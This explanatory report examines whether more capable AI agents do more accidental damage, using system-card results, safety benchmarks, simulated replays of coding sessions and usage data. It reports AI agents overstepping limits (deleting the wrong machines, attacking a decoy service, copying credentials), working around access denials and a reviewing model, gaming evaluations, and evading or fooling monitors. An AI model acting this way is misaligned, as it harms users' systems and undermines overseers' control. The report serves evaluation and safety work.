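An agent can avoid overwriting anyone's work by doing nothing, so OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card adds a second score for tasks where the model both avoided overwriting and got the right result. The difference between the two scores shows how often a model avoided overwriting but didn't get the right result.

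| Model | Overwrote something | Harmless, but the result was wrong or incomplete | Harmless and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 44% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 39% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 19% | 44% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27% | 41% | 32% |

Every model was harmless but unsuccessful in about four tasks out of ten. GPT-5.5 therefore did the job safely less than half the time, despite its avoidance score of 0.88.

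Sol is the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, Terra is a cheaper model, and Luna is the cheapest. The more capable models overwrote less and finished more tasks. Luna overwrote something in 84 tasks for every 100 it completed safely, compared with 39 for Sol. OpenAI released the three models together and trained all of them to avoid overwriting, so this is fairly good evidence that skill reduces this kind of damage. A better programmer can presumably find more ways to finish a task without removing somebody else's changes.

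By contrast, Sol is newer and more capable than GPT-5.5, yet it overwrote something about 40% more often. Sol may have been less careful, or the cautious prompting may have helped GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 had that prompting in this comparison.

### Accidents in office software

GPT-6 Astra was the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released when it came out in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no section on the overwriting test, but the company tested the model on a wider range of accidents. The agents worked in realistic email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales software. OpenAI deliberately made mistakes easy by including ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and easily confused items, but every task could be completed safely.

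Each model did the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which is instructions on when to stop and ask the user. The percentages below are from OpenAI. The last two columns also include harms such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data.

| Model | Destructive actions, no policy | Destructive actions, with policy | All unintended harm, no policy | All unintended harm, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
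| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.4% | 0.0% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.4% | 0.0% | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Sol did best of the GPT-5.6 models in the overwriting test but had the highest rate of destructive actions in this one. The difference is weak evidence, because reliably telling 2.9% from 2.4% would take roughly 16,000 runs of each model. Terra, the middle model, caused the least harm of the three overall. The GPT-5.6 results give no evidence that harm rises or falls steadily with capability.

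Astra is both the most capable of the four and by far the safest. OpenAI had trained it to be careful with consequential actions and to follow the confirmation policy, so its results, like the overwriting scores, may reflect training rather than capability. Given how capable Astra is, it probably didn't avoid damage just by getting stuck, but OpenAI doesn't report how many of these tasks each model finished, so readers can't check this.

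Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of cases without the confirmation policy and in 0.3% with it. The difference is probably chance, because instructions to ask permission are unlikely to have caused the disruption. Astra's scores of zero therefore don't mean that it never does damage.

### An attack outside the assignment

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack a system it had no permission to attack. It chose some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the test that the agents behind the break-in had been taking, and hid a second copy of the flag in a honeypot, a separate decoy service that records anyone who breaks into it. The models had permission to attack only the assigned target, so an attack on the decoy was harm that nobody had requested.

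In the version of the test OpenAI published in late September, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoy in 59.6% of runs and succeeded in 53.0%. GPT-5.6 Luna attacked it in 19.7% and succeeded in 9.9%. These figures separate two factors in the damage formula, a (the chance that an agent attempts something harmful) and s (the chance that the attempt works). Sol did about 5.4 times as much harm as Luna. A factor of about three comes from its greater willingness to attack, and a factor of about 1.8 comes from its greater skill, since 89% of its attacks succeeded, compared with 50% of Luna's.

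Sol's willingness may be partly due to skill. A weaker model might not notice the decoy's weakness, or might run out of ideas before trying to exploit it. The more capable of the two GPT-5.6 models was also the more harmful on this test.

Astra never attacked the decoy, although it was almost certainly able to. On Sandbox Bench, another of OpenAI's hacking tests, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol against one. Astra also solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Sol. OpenAI penalised Astra for cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks, and that training appears to have carried over to this test, even though OpenAI didn't train Astra on decoys like this one.

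The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some of those runs, it invented false identities to get harmful code accepted into other people's software. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how much that affected its actions.

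Awareness of being tested could also make a model look safer than it is. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort level. Apollo therefore didn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests as substantial evidence about the model.

### Four models, two targets and eight runs

A small study from outside the AI companies seems to support the idea that more capable agents do more damage. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Ho, compared four models at breaking into systems to find their weaknesses. Companies hire people to do this and expect them not to disrupt the business.

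Each of the four models had thirty minutes on a website holding personal data and thirty minutes on a simulated water-treatment plant. All four had the same instructions, tools and harness. Every twenty seconds, a program checked that the target still worked for ordinary users and, at the plant, that chemical levels were safe.

| Model | Plant: flaws found (of 10) | Plant: checks passed | Website: flaws found (of 11) | Website: checks passed | Website: records exposed |
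|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 8 | 17% | 7 | 65% | 4,659 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 2 | 100% | 8 | 100% | 21,619 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Claude Haiku found most of the plant's flaws and left it working properly for about a sixth of the test. It also made one unsafe change to the plant's state. The other three models found one or two flaws each and disturbed nothing.

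Ho concludes that models that found more flaws tended to interfere more with availability. But Claude Haiku caused all of that interference. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found one more flaw on the website than Haiku did, and the site stayed up throughout. Codex Mini did its damage by repeatedly opening pages of personal records. The total of 21,619 records includes repeat requests for the same record, so fewer people than that were affected.

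Ho asked the models to prove that each flaw could be exploited, so some exposure of data was part of the task. A fairer measure of harm is the number of records exposed per flaw found. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, which did slightly better at the task, exposed about 2,700 records for each flaw it found on the website, four times as many as Claude Haiku, which exposed about 670. But Haiku was far more disruptive, so which model did more damage depends on whether the owner cares more about privacy or about staying online.

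Qwen3 and Gemini Flash Lite hardly got into the system, which is why they look like the safest models in the study. An agent that did nothing for half an hour would presumably have passed just as many checks and exposed just as few records. Their results are therefore almost no evidence of how careful they would be with access to a working system.

Ho also estimated how much of the variation in safety came from the models and how much from the targets. Each run's safety score was the average of its availability score and a second score for how well the model handled data or the plant's controls. The calculation attributes variation to the model when one model scores badly on both targets, and to the target when every model scores worse at the plant. The rest is the interaction, where a model does badly on one target but not the other. The model accounted for 75% of the variation, the interaction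 for 22% and the target for 3%.

The 75% depends entirely on Claude Haiku. Without Haiku, the same calculation on Ho's published scores puts the model's share at zero. Five of the six remaining runs have identical scores, and the exception is GPT-5.1 Codex Mini's run on the website. We can't tell from one run whether that model is generally less safe or just did badly on that target.

The analysis also can't separate the interaction from luck, because each model attempted each target only once. Haiku might knock out the plant on every run, or it might have done so this time because of one unlucky command. Running each combination twenty times would help distinguish these possibilities. Ho couldn't afford more runs or the most advanced models, and warns against treating the results as a ranking.

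Even if the 75% figure were reliable, it would show only that some models are safer than others. The calculation doesn't include the number of flaws found, so it can't show that more capable models do more harm.

### Older and larger benchmarks

It has been difficult to tell careful models from stuck ones since at least 2023, when Ruan and colleagues published ToolEmu. In this test, one language model imitates the tools that another is using, so nothing real can break. The users in its 144 cases meant no harm, but their instructions left out something important. Even the safest agent made a risky mistake in 23.9% of cases.

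GPT-4 made fewer damaging mistakes than the weaker GPT-3.5. The still weaker Vicuna models also looked safer than GPT-3.5, but mainly because they used the tools too badly to cause much harm. Damage was therefore highest among mid-range models, which could act effectively but didn't foresee the consequences well.

Later benchmarks used more realistic tools and stronger models. OpenAgentSafety, from 2025, gives agents real browsers, file systems and shells in more than 350 tasks. In tasks where unsafe behaviour could arise, five models behaved unsafely at rates ranging from 51.2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 72.7% for o3-mini. Some tasks include a malicious user or a manipulative colleague, so these rates don't measure accidents alone.

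PropensityBench offers models a harmful tool and puts them under pressure to use it, for example with a deadline. OpenAI's o3 used the harmful tool in 10.5% of cases under pressure, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79%. Both were among the leading models of their time, which fits the benchmark's finding that general capability was largely unrelated to safe behaviour.

ODCV-Bench, published in December 2025, produced an even wider gap between models. It gives agents a performance target that is easier to reach by breaking a rule, and compares 12 models in 40 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 broke the rules in 1.3% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 71.4%. Capability can't plausibly explain this gap, because both were among the strongest models available.

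These benchmarks mostly count decisions to break a rule or take a risk rather than the damage that follows. They are better evidence about overeagerness than about the kind of mistake that deleted Shumer's files.

### An inconsistent relation

The tests show no consistent relation between capability and accidental damage. In the overwriting test, the more capable GPT-5.6 models did less damage. In the decoy test, Sol did several times as much harm as the weaker Luna, but GPT-6 Astra did less than either, though it is more capable than both. The largest differences in PropensityBench and ODCV-Bench are between models of similar ability.

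There is a plausible reason for this. An agent needs some skill to get far enough into a job to break anything, which is why Qwen3 and Gemini Flash Lite left Ho's plant alone. Above that level, more skill gives an agent more ways to do harm but also makes it better at noticing that a database is live or finding a safer way to finish. Which effect is larger depends on the task and on how the developer trained the model.

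Knowing only that one agent did more damage than another in a fair test therefore isn't enough to tell which is more capable. The exception is an agent that damages nothing and accomplishes nothing, and the evidence that it is unskilled is its lack of progress.

Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, which it had trained to behave well in situations like these. Independent researchers could learn more by running the overwriting test on models from several companies and, as OpenAI now does, scoring correct results as well as damage.

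### Changing the permissions and keeping the model

If damage depends mainly on access, the same model should cause very different amounts of damage under different permissions. A researcher could test this by giving one model the same jobs with full access, with access to staging only, and with permission to read but not delete. Such experiments seem to be rare, and none of the tests above is one.

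Several tests keep the model fixed and change its instructions. The confirmation policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended harm by nearly 11 percentage points, from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its destructive actions from 2.9% to zero. Replacing Sol with Astra, without the policy, cut the rate of unintended harm by about 15 points, to 3.4%. UK AISI found an even stronger effect of instructions in its simulated hacking test, where Astra's malicious actions fell from 60 in 499 runs to two in 500 when the rules excluded the internet more explicitly.

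Restricting an agent's permissions is more reliable than giving it instructions, because the model can ignore instructions, as Replit's agent ignored Jason Lemkin's code freeze. Removing the agent's right to delete prevents deletion whatever the model does, provided it has no other way to get that access.

Another of OpenAI's tests shows why that condition matters. It starts just after an agent has hit a barrier, such as a message denying it access, and records whether the agent stops or looks for a way around. At its highest effort level, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, but the PocketOS agent did much the same when its login failed. Narrower permissions might therefore prevent less damage with a persistent model than with one that stops at the first refusal. Measuring the difference would require an experiment that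 varies both the permissions and the model's persistence.

Agents are less likely to try to bypass a barrier that comes with an explanation. In a related test, a second model had just rejected a command as unsafe and told the agent not to try anything similar. Astra never tried to get past the rejection. Sol tried in 5% of runs, nearly always by repeating a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited a gap in how OpenAI had set up the reviewing model.

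OpenAI came closest to varying permissions in its tests of dots, a service in which Astra works for long periods on a user's behalf. In 49 episodes, something changed partway through the job, such as the user withdrawing permission for an action. Astra behaved correctly in 45 of them, including all 17 in which the permission explicitly changed. These tests measure whether Astra notices and respects a change in permission, but not how much less damage it does with less access.

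The length of the work also mattered. OpenAI gave the same service a chain of related tasks in which the limits often changed without anyone saying so. The agent moderately overstepped its authority in 8.6% of samples with seven tasks and 19.7% of samples with twelve, but never did so severely. If each task carried the same independent risk, the rate for twelve tasks would be only about 14%. Long assignments may therefore be riskier than the number of tasks alone would suggest, perhaps because an agent carries a permission over from an earlier task to one where it no longer applies.

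Security researchers have built a framework that they could adapt to test permissions properly. *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, by Hofer, Fischer and Baader, describes how the security company Snyk compares models by giving each one the same tools, data and instructions. Snyk tests the models in four kinds of agent: a chatbot with no tools, a coding agent with a shell, a personnel assistant and a general personal assistant. It counts successful attacks by outsiders rather than accidents, so its scores don't answer this report's question.

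Their results do show that more tools don't always mean a higher risk score. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 152 as a chatbot and 100 as a coding agent, with higher scores meaning more risk. But chatbots and coding agents face different attacks, and those on chatbots include persuading them to write harmful text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of permissions.

The personnel assistant offers a cleaner comparison. Hofer and colleagues deliberately gave it a salary tool that returns any employee's pay to anyone who asks, and told the model in writing not to reveal it. A researcher could add a check to the tool so that it returned only the user's own salary, and leave everything else unchanged. The same method would work for accidents, with a delete command that can reach either every database or only the test copy. Snyk's system can already pause an agent, rewind it and continue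 from the same point, so a researcher could run the model many times from just before it chooses whether to delete something, changing only what the command can reach.

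## What simulations and records of real use show

OpenAI already rewinds agents in a similar way, but it changes the model and keeps the permissions the same. Before releasing a model, the company takes conversations that people had with an earlier one, cuts each off partway, and has the new model continue. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI describe this method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Most of the tests in the previous section put models in situations designed to cause mistakes. Replayed conversations come from ordinary work, so they give a better idea of how often a model will do something wrong in real use.

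### Replaying a coding session

A chat is fairly easy to replay because the new model only has to write the next answer. A coding session may contain hundreds of commands, and their results depend on files and services that have since changed. OpenAI also can't let an unreleased model run those commands on live systems, because it might cause the damage the researchers are trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore use a second language model to simulate the computer. This simulator has access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of how real tools responded in other sessions, and read-only versions of network services. If the agent tries to delete a database, the simulator writes a plausible response and no real data is lost.

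The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex. To check how realistic the simulation was, they showed a language model the real ending of a session and a simulated one, and asked which was real. If the simulation were perfect, the model would choose the simulated ending half the time. Simulated endings won 11.6% of these comparisons without the extra information and 49.5% with all of it.

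Realism matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In a separate experiment with ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use. It classed at least 98.9% of the samples from every group of conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of replayed conversations, roughly the same share as for real ones.

### GPT-5.6 Sol compared with GPT-5.5

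Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used both Sol and GPT-5.5 to replay its staff's coding sessions. Both models started from the same points, with the same instructions and simulated tools. An automated monitor then classified everything each model did in response to the last message, and gave any misbehaviour a severity from 0 to 4.

Most misbehaviour was mild, such as overstating how well a job had gone. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Severity 4 covers only actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has never seen Sol take one.

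Sol took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of Sol, and published summaries of three cases. In one, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, which OpenAI calls 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed the programs running there and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped after the user objected.

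Deleting the wrong machines took no more skill than deleting the right ones. A less persistent model might have reported that it couldn't find the names. An account with permission to delete only the three named machines would also have prevented the damage.

OpenAI gives the rates of these actions only in a chart, and says in the text that they remain low in absolute terms. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the longest bar at 0.00251, or about one in 400. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, gives nearly the same figure and identifies the behaviour as circumventing restrictions, so the figure isn't a rate of deletions. Both dispute that the rate is low.

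The reported rate is one in 400 tasks, but the monitor classified only one turn from each replayed session. If the same rate applied to every turn, a programmer who gave an agent 20 instructions a day would see this behaviour about once every 20 working days, and a company with 1,000 such programmers would see about 50 cases a day. Whether that is low depends on what the agents can access.

### What the replay can miss

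OpenAI's scale measures how strongly a user would object to an action, not how much they lose. Deleting an almost empty storage folder without permission could be a severity 3 action, while an honest mistake that destroyed a company's records might get a lower score or none. OpenAI identifies misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and a model that mistakes a folder for a temporary one may write nothing suspicious. thezvi objects that the method tends to catch only models whose reasoning looks guilty. OpenAI includes carelessness in its definition of misbehaviour, so the monitor probably catches some mistakes. But the result is better evidence that Sol is overeager than that it makes more errors like the one that deleted Matt Shumer's files.

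The simulation of Sol was also imperfect. When Sol acted as the judge, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 42% of the time, somewhat less than the ideal 50%. An unrealistic simulator should affect both models, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than either model's absolute rate, though the simulator could still exaggerate the difference. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so a simulator that produced too many failures might cause more misbehavior in a persistent model than in one that gives up. The similar increase in real internal use makes it less likely that simulator failures explain the whole difference.

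OpenAI has compared the method's forecasts for ChatGPT with what happened after release, and the results are mixed. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But it underestimated GPT-5.4's rate of "calculator hacking" by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers mostly blame a mismatch between the simulated and real systems, which they say they have since fixed.

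OpenAI warns that its coding results come from its own staff and don't directly measure the risk to the public. Its staff often use the highest reasoning-effort settings, at which a model uses the most computation. They also do a lot of AI research and may notice a mistake sooner than a beginner would, so the public rate could be higher or lower.

### Newer models that overstep more, and less

Sol is more capable than GPT-5.5 and overstepped more, which fits the idea that damage rises with capability. GPT-5.5 also behaved slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, in a replay described by Askayo (2026), though nearly all of the difference was in low-severity behavior.

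By contrast, the next upgrade, GPT-6 Astra, received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol when OpenAI ran it on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in simulation. According to hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Claude Mythos Preview was also less destructive than the older Claude Opus 4.6 when Anthropic replayed sessions from Claude Code. In a separate test of destructive actions on production systems, the failure rate fell from 25.0% for Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview.

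In these four comparisons, the more capable model behaved worse twice and better twice. The companies also changed their training between models, so the replays can't isolate the effect of capability. But they are evidence against any simple rule that more capable models overstep more.

OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers asked it to. Astra may therefore have received fewer flags partly because the monitor missed some of its misbehaviour. METR (2026) raised this possibility when it evaluated Sol, warning that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying because it might have learned to evade detection. Evasion matters less for deletions than for deception, since a command that deletes a database appears in the record whatever the model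 wrote beforehand. But a monitor may need the reasoning to tell whether the user wanted the database deleted.

Replays are also poor at finding very rare accidents. If a model destroys something important once in 100,000 tasks, a sample of 54,000 tasks will contain no examples about 58% of the time. Reports of real use have the same problem. Rathod (2026) points out that all the severe incidents in Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview involved earlier versions that its staff had used internally. The final version may well be safer, but without knowing how much work each version did, we can't tell how reassuring its lack of severe incidents is.

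### Persistence as skill and as willingness

OpenAI suspects that Sol overstepped more than GPT-5.5 partly because it is more persistent at the highest reasoning efforts. The effect could also be stronger when the model's standing instructions emphasised persistence.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem with an unreleased model that can work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way to continue. OpenAI paused its staff's access to the model and added training and monitoring before restoring access.

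Persistence can increase both success and damage. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent's job is blocked, and each workaround it tries has a 20% chance of finishing the job and, independently, a 1% chance of destroying something. An agent that stops after one attempt finishes 20% of its jobs and does damage in 1% of them. An agent that makes up to ten attempts, stopping when it succeeds, finishes 89% and does damage in about 4%. The second agent is no more skilled or reckless on any single attempt, but it would score much higher on a benchmark and cause about four times as many accidents.

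This is probably the best case for a direct link between damage and capability, since the more destructive agent is also the more capable one if capability is measured by finished jobs. But persistence has at least two parts, which the example doesn't separate.

Keeping a long job on track is a capability, because an agent has to remember what it has tried, notice when an approach has failed, and keep the user's instructions in mind. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember helped them stay within their limits for longer. Some of the overstepping in those sessions therefore came from a lack of skill, and a more capable agent would have overstepped less.

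Carrying on after a refusal is mostly a propensity. A model that can work for ten hours can also stop after ten minutes to ask a question, and its standing instructions can change which it does without changing how good it is at programming. This propensity can also be weaker in a more capable model. Astra is more capable than Sol but looked for a way around a barrier much less often in OpenAI's tests. A developer can therefore try to build an agent that keeps working on a hard problem but stops when it is denied access.

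Persistence also makes capability harder to measure. METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Sol often broke the rules or exploited loopholes. Transformer reports that the estimate was about 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider either figure a robust measurement. The estimate depended heavily on how the evaluators scored cheating, so even a test designed to measure capability can partly measure a model's propensity to cheat.

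### How much access users give their agents

Access is fixed in the replays, but in real use people choose how much to give. Claude Code users can write rules that let certain commands run without approval. According to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for Bash by June.

Some of these rules let an agent run almost any command without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, and a Python program can delete files as easily as a shell command can. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, nearly half of active users had given their agents this much access, and in the second, about a quarter had. The share was growing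 by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Skipping approval is even more common. At some point, 62% of users had either turned off all approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command. This figure overstates how many people run agents with no checks, because it includes anyone who clicked the button once for a harmless command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval turned off, which is a better guide to everyday practice.

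These figures partly support the fourth reading, that the system around the model is to blame. They show that many agents could do a great deal of damage with one wrong command, but not how often agents issue such commands, or how much more often the commands do harm when nobody has to approve them.

Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, Anthropic found serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested in 6.3% of those where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those that used its automated reviewer.

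Anthropic was again arguing for its own product, and it didn't assign sessions to the two groups at random. People who had chosen the reviewer may have been more experienced or used it for different work. The sessions came only from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and they may differ from other users.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of each group it flagged. If it flagged 1% of the sessions with manual approval and 3% of those with the reviewer, serious unintended harm would have occurred in at least 0.063% of all manual-approval sessions and 0.072% of all reviewer sessions. The reviewer would then look slightly worse. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but the published figures don't rule it out. The experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence about approval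 because the testers and the reviewer judged the same dangerous commands.

Anthropic's measure of severity also depends heavily on access. A reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0, and deleting rows from a production database scores 7. The same mistaken command could get either score depending on where it ran. A model whose users gave it more access would tend to have higher scores even if it made the same mistakes. OpenAI's scale depends less on the size of the loss, so a severity 3 at OpenAI has no fixed equivalent on Anthropic's scale.

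### Why counts of incidents need a denominator

Epidemiologists use "exposure" to mean how much opportunity people had to come to harm. An airline that flies a million passengers will probably have more medical emergencies on board than one that flies a thousand, even if both look after people equally well. Similarly, an agent has more exposure if it runs more sessions, does longer jobs or has more access.

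In the invented example below, users report six times as many deletions by a newer model as by an older one. All the deletions happened in sessions with full access.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deletions | 10 | 60 |
| Sessions | 1 million | 3 million |
| Deletions per million sessions | 10 | 20 |
| Commands per session | 20 | 60 |
| Deletions per million commands | 0.5 | 0.33 |
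| Share of sessions with full access | 10% | 40% |
| Deletions per million commands with full access | 5 | 0.83 |

The newer model makes six times as many deletions in total and twice as many per session. But its sessions are longer, so it makes fewer deletions per command. Among commands run with full access, its deletion rate is one-sixth of the older model's. The argument from wider access predicts this kind of reversal, because people give better models longer jobs and more permissions.

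Dividing by commands isn't always fair either. If the newer model needs three times as many commands to do the same job, its rate will look lower even if it does as much harm per job. The best denominator would usually be the number of comparable jobs finished with the same access. Companies can count sessions and commands automatically, but deciding whether two jobs are comparable takes judgement.

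Exposure can change quickly in real use. In Anthropic's earlier study of autonomy, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in about three months. If the chance of an accident per minute had stayed the same, the longest sessions would have become nearly twice as risky.

The kind of work also matters. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI also updated the models' instructions during those periods, so not all of the variation came from users. For the kinds of misbehaviour that varied most, the differences between models were larger than the variation within one model's period of use. But two counts taken a month apart could differ substantially even if nobody had changed the model.

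The same arithmetic applies when people attribute deletions to permissions. Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison, said that GPT-5.6's deletions happened most commonly in full access mode, but he didn't say how many sessions used that mode. Suppose 80% of the deletions happened with full access. If a quarter of all sessions had it, those sessions were 12 times as likely as the others to end in a deletion. If 80% of sessions had it, the rate was the same with or without it. The first possibility seems much more likely, since a sandbox blocks many deletions, but Sottiaux's statement alone doesn't establish it.

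Counts of damage also leave out attempts that a person or system stopped. In a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are small groups of programs running on shared computers. It also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs using hundreds of processors. An automated reviewer blocked the commands, so a count of losses would omit this session. Someone comparing models would want to include it, because the attempt is better evidence about the model than the outcome is.

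A company that runs several models could solve most of these problems by assigning sessions to them at random. The groups would then have similar users, jobs and permissions, and the company could count blocked attempts as well as losses. If one model deleted something important in 1 in 10,000 sessions and another in 2 in 10,000, detecting the difference reliably would take about 235,000 sessions for each model. That is far more than an outside researcher could afford, but not many for a company with millions of users. The company would also have to decide beforehand what counts as an unwanted deletion.

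## How developers, security bodies, regulators and the press classify such damage

How people classify an unwanted deletion, such as the PocketOS one, depends partly on what they want to do about it. A developer may have to decide whether to restrict a model, while a security engineer wants to prevent another deletion. Regulators want to know which risks to watch, and newspaper readers often want to know who is to blame.

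### Where system cards put deletions

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 covers deletions and hacking skill in different parts. The chapter on model safety includes the overwriting test, alongside tests of whether the model produces banned content. The chapter on alignment, meaning whether a model does what people intend, includes the replayed coding sessions and the case from OpenAI's own use of Sol in which the model deleted the wrong virtual machines. OpenAI assesses hacking skill under its Preparedness Framework, a scheme for rating dangerous capabilities, and rates all three GPT-5.6 models High.

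How OpenAI classifies a result affects its response. It accompanied the High rating with stronger filters on hacking requests, and it reserves the most sensitive hacking capabilities for trusted defenders. For unwanted deletions, it relied on training and advised users to supervise the model's work, particularly in long sessions. OpenAI described Sol's score as slightly worse than GPT-5.5's. If it thought damage measured capability, Sol's extra overwriting would have been a reason to rate the model as more dangerous. Anthropic likewise discussed the reckless actions of Claude Mythos Preview as a matter of alignment.

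The placement is evidence of how the companies think, but it doesn't show that they are right. Skill may still matter to safety, since Sol did better than the smaller Terra and Luna on the overwriting test.

The card covers destructive actions a third time in a test of whether a monitor can detect them by reading only the model's reasoning. Sol's score rose sharply because it described its planned deletions more openly than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI warns that this doesn't necessarily mean Sol deleted more. The score is useful for designing a monitor, but not for ranking models.

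One of the cases in the alignment chapter resembles the PocketOS deletion. A user asked Sol to keep a series of jobs running, and one job couldn't read its files. Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. OpenAI can respond by retraining the model. The user can't do that, but could move the credentials somewhere the agent can't read them.

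### Excessive agency

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, classifies such cases by what the user or developer can change. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output cause damage, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". An attacker may set it off, and so may a badly written request or "just a poorly-performing model". OWASP traces the weakness itself to one or more of three causes:

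- Excessive functionality means that a tool can do things the job doesn't require. For example, an agent that only has to read documents might have a tool that can also delete them.
- Excessive permissions means that the tool's account has rights the job doesn't require. A tool for reading a database might log in with an account that can also delete records.
- Excessive autonomy means that nobody has to approve a high-impact action, such as deleting a user's documents, before it happens.

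At PocketOS, the permissions were excessive because a token created for managing web domains could also delete the live volume. The autonomy was also excessive because Railway deleted the volume without asking anyone to confirm.

It is harder to say whether the PocketOS agent had too many functions. OWASP advises developers to avoid open-ended tools such as a shell where possible. For example, an agent that only has to save a file can have a tool that does nothing else. But programmers use coding agents largely because they can install software, run tests and handle unexpected problems. Few programmers would give up the shell, so most have to rely more on limiting permissions and requiring approval.

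OWASP also recommends limiting how many actions an agent can take in a given time. It presents this as a way to reduce damage rather than prevent it, since people have longer to notice that something is wrong. This could help against an agent that deletes files one by one, but it could not have helped at PocketOS, where a single request deleted everything.

Some organisations define the category more narrowly. *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for Android app developers, describes someone tricking a model with overly broad permissions into doing harm. Nobody tricked the PocketOS agent, so a developer who thought only about attackers might overlook such an accident.

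In August 2026, excessive agency rose from sixth to third on OWASP's list of the ten most serious risks in applications built on language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP (2026) says the new edition draws on thousands of real incidents, but the ranking isn't based only on their number. Prompt injection, in which text fed to a model changes its behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend, came first even though it wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low number of incidents to the work security teams already do to stop it. The rise of excessive agency therefore shows that security practitioners are more worried about it, but accidents may not have become more common.

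### Fixing a system and ranking models

A test can provide good evidence about a repair even if it isn't much use for ranking models. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) reports that leading models acting alone broke running databases 13 times. PostgresAI, which sells database tools, then divided the work among three roles. One model investigates the problem, drafts a change and tests it on a copy of the database. A second model reviews the change and can reject it or send it back. Only an ordinary program with fixed steps can alter the live database, and it applies only approved changes.

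This arrangement stopped 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 99.7% of the safe ones. PostgresAI was testing its own design, but the result is unlikely to be luck, because an arrangement that caught only half of such changes would catch at least 12 out of 13 less than 0.2% of the time.

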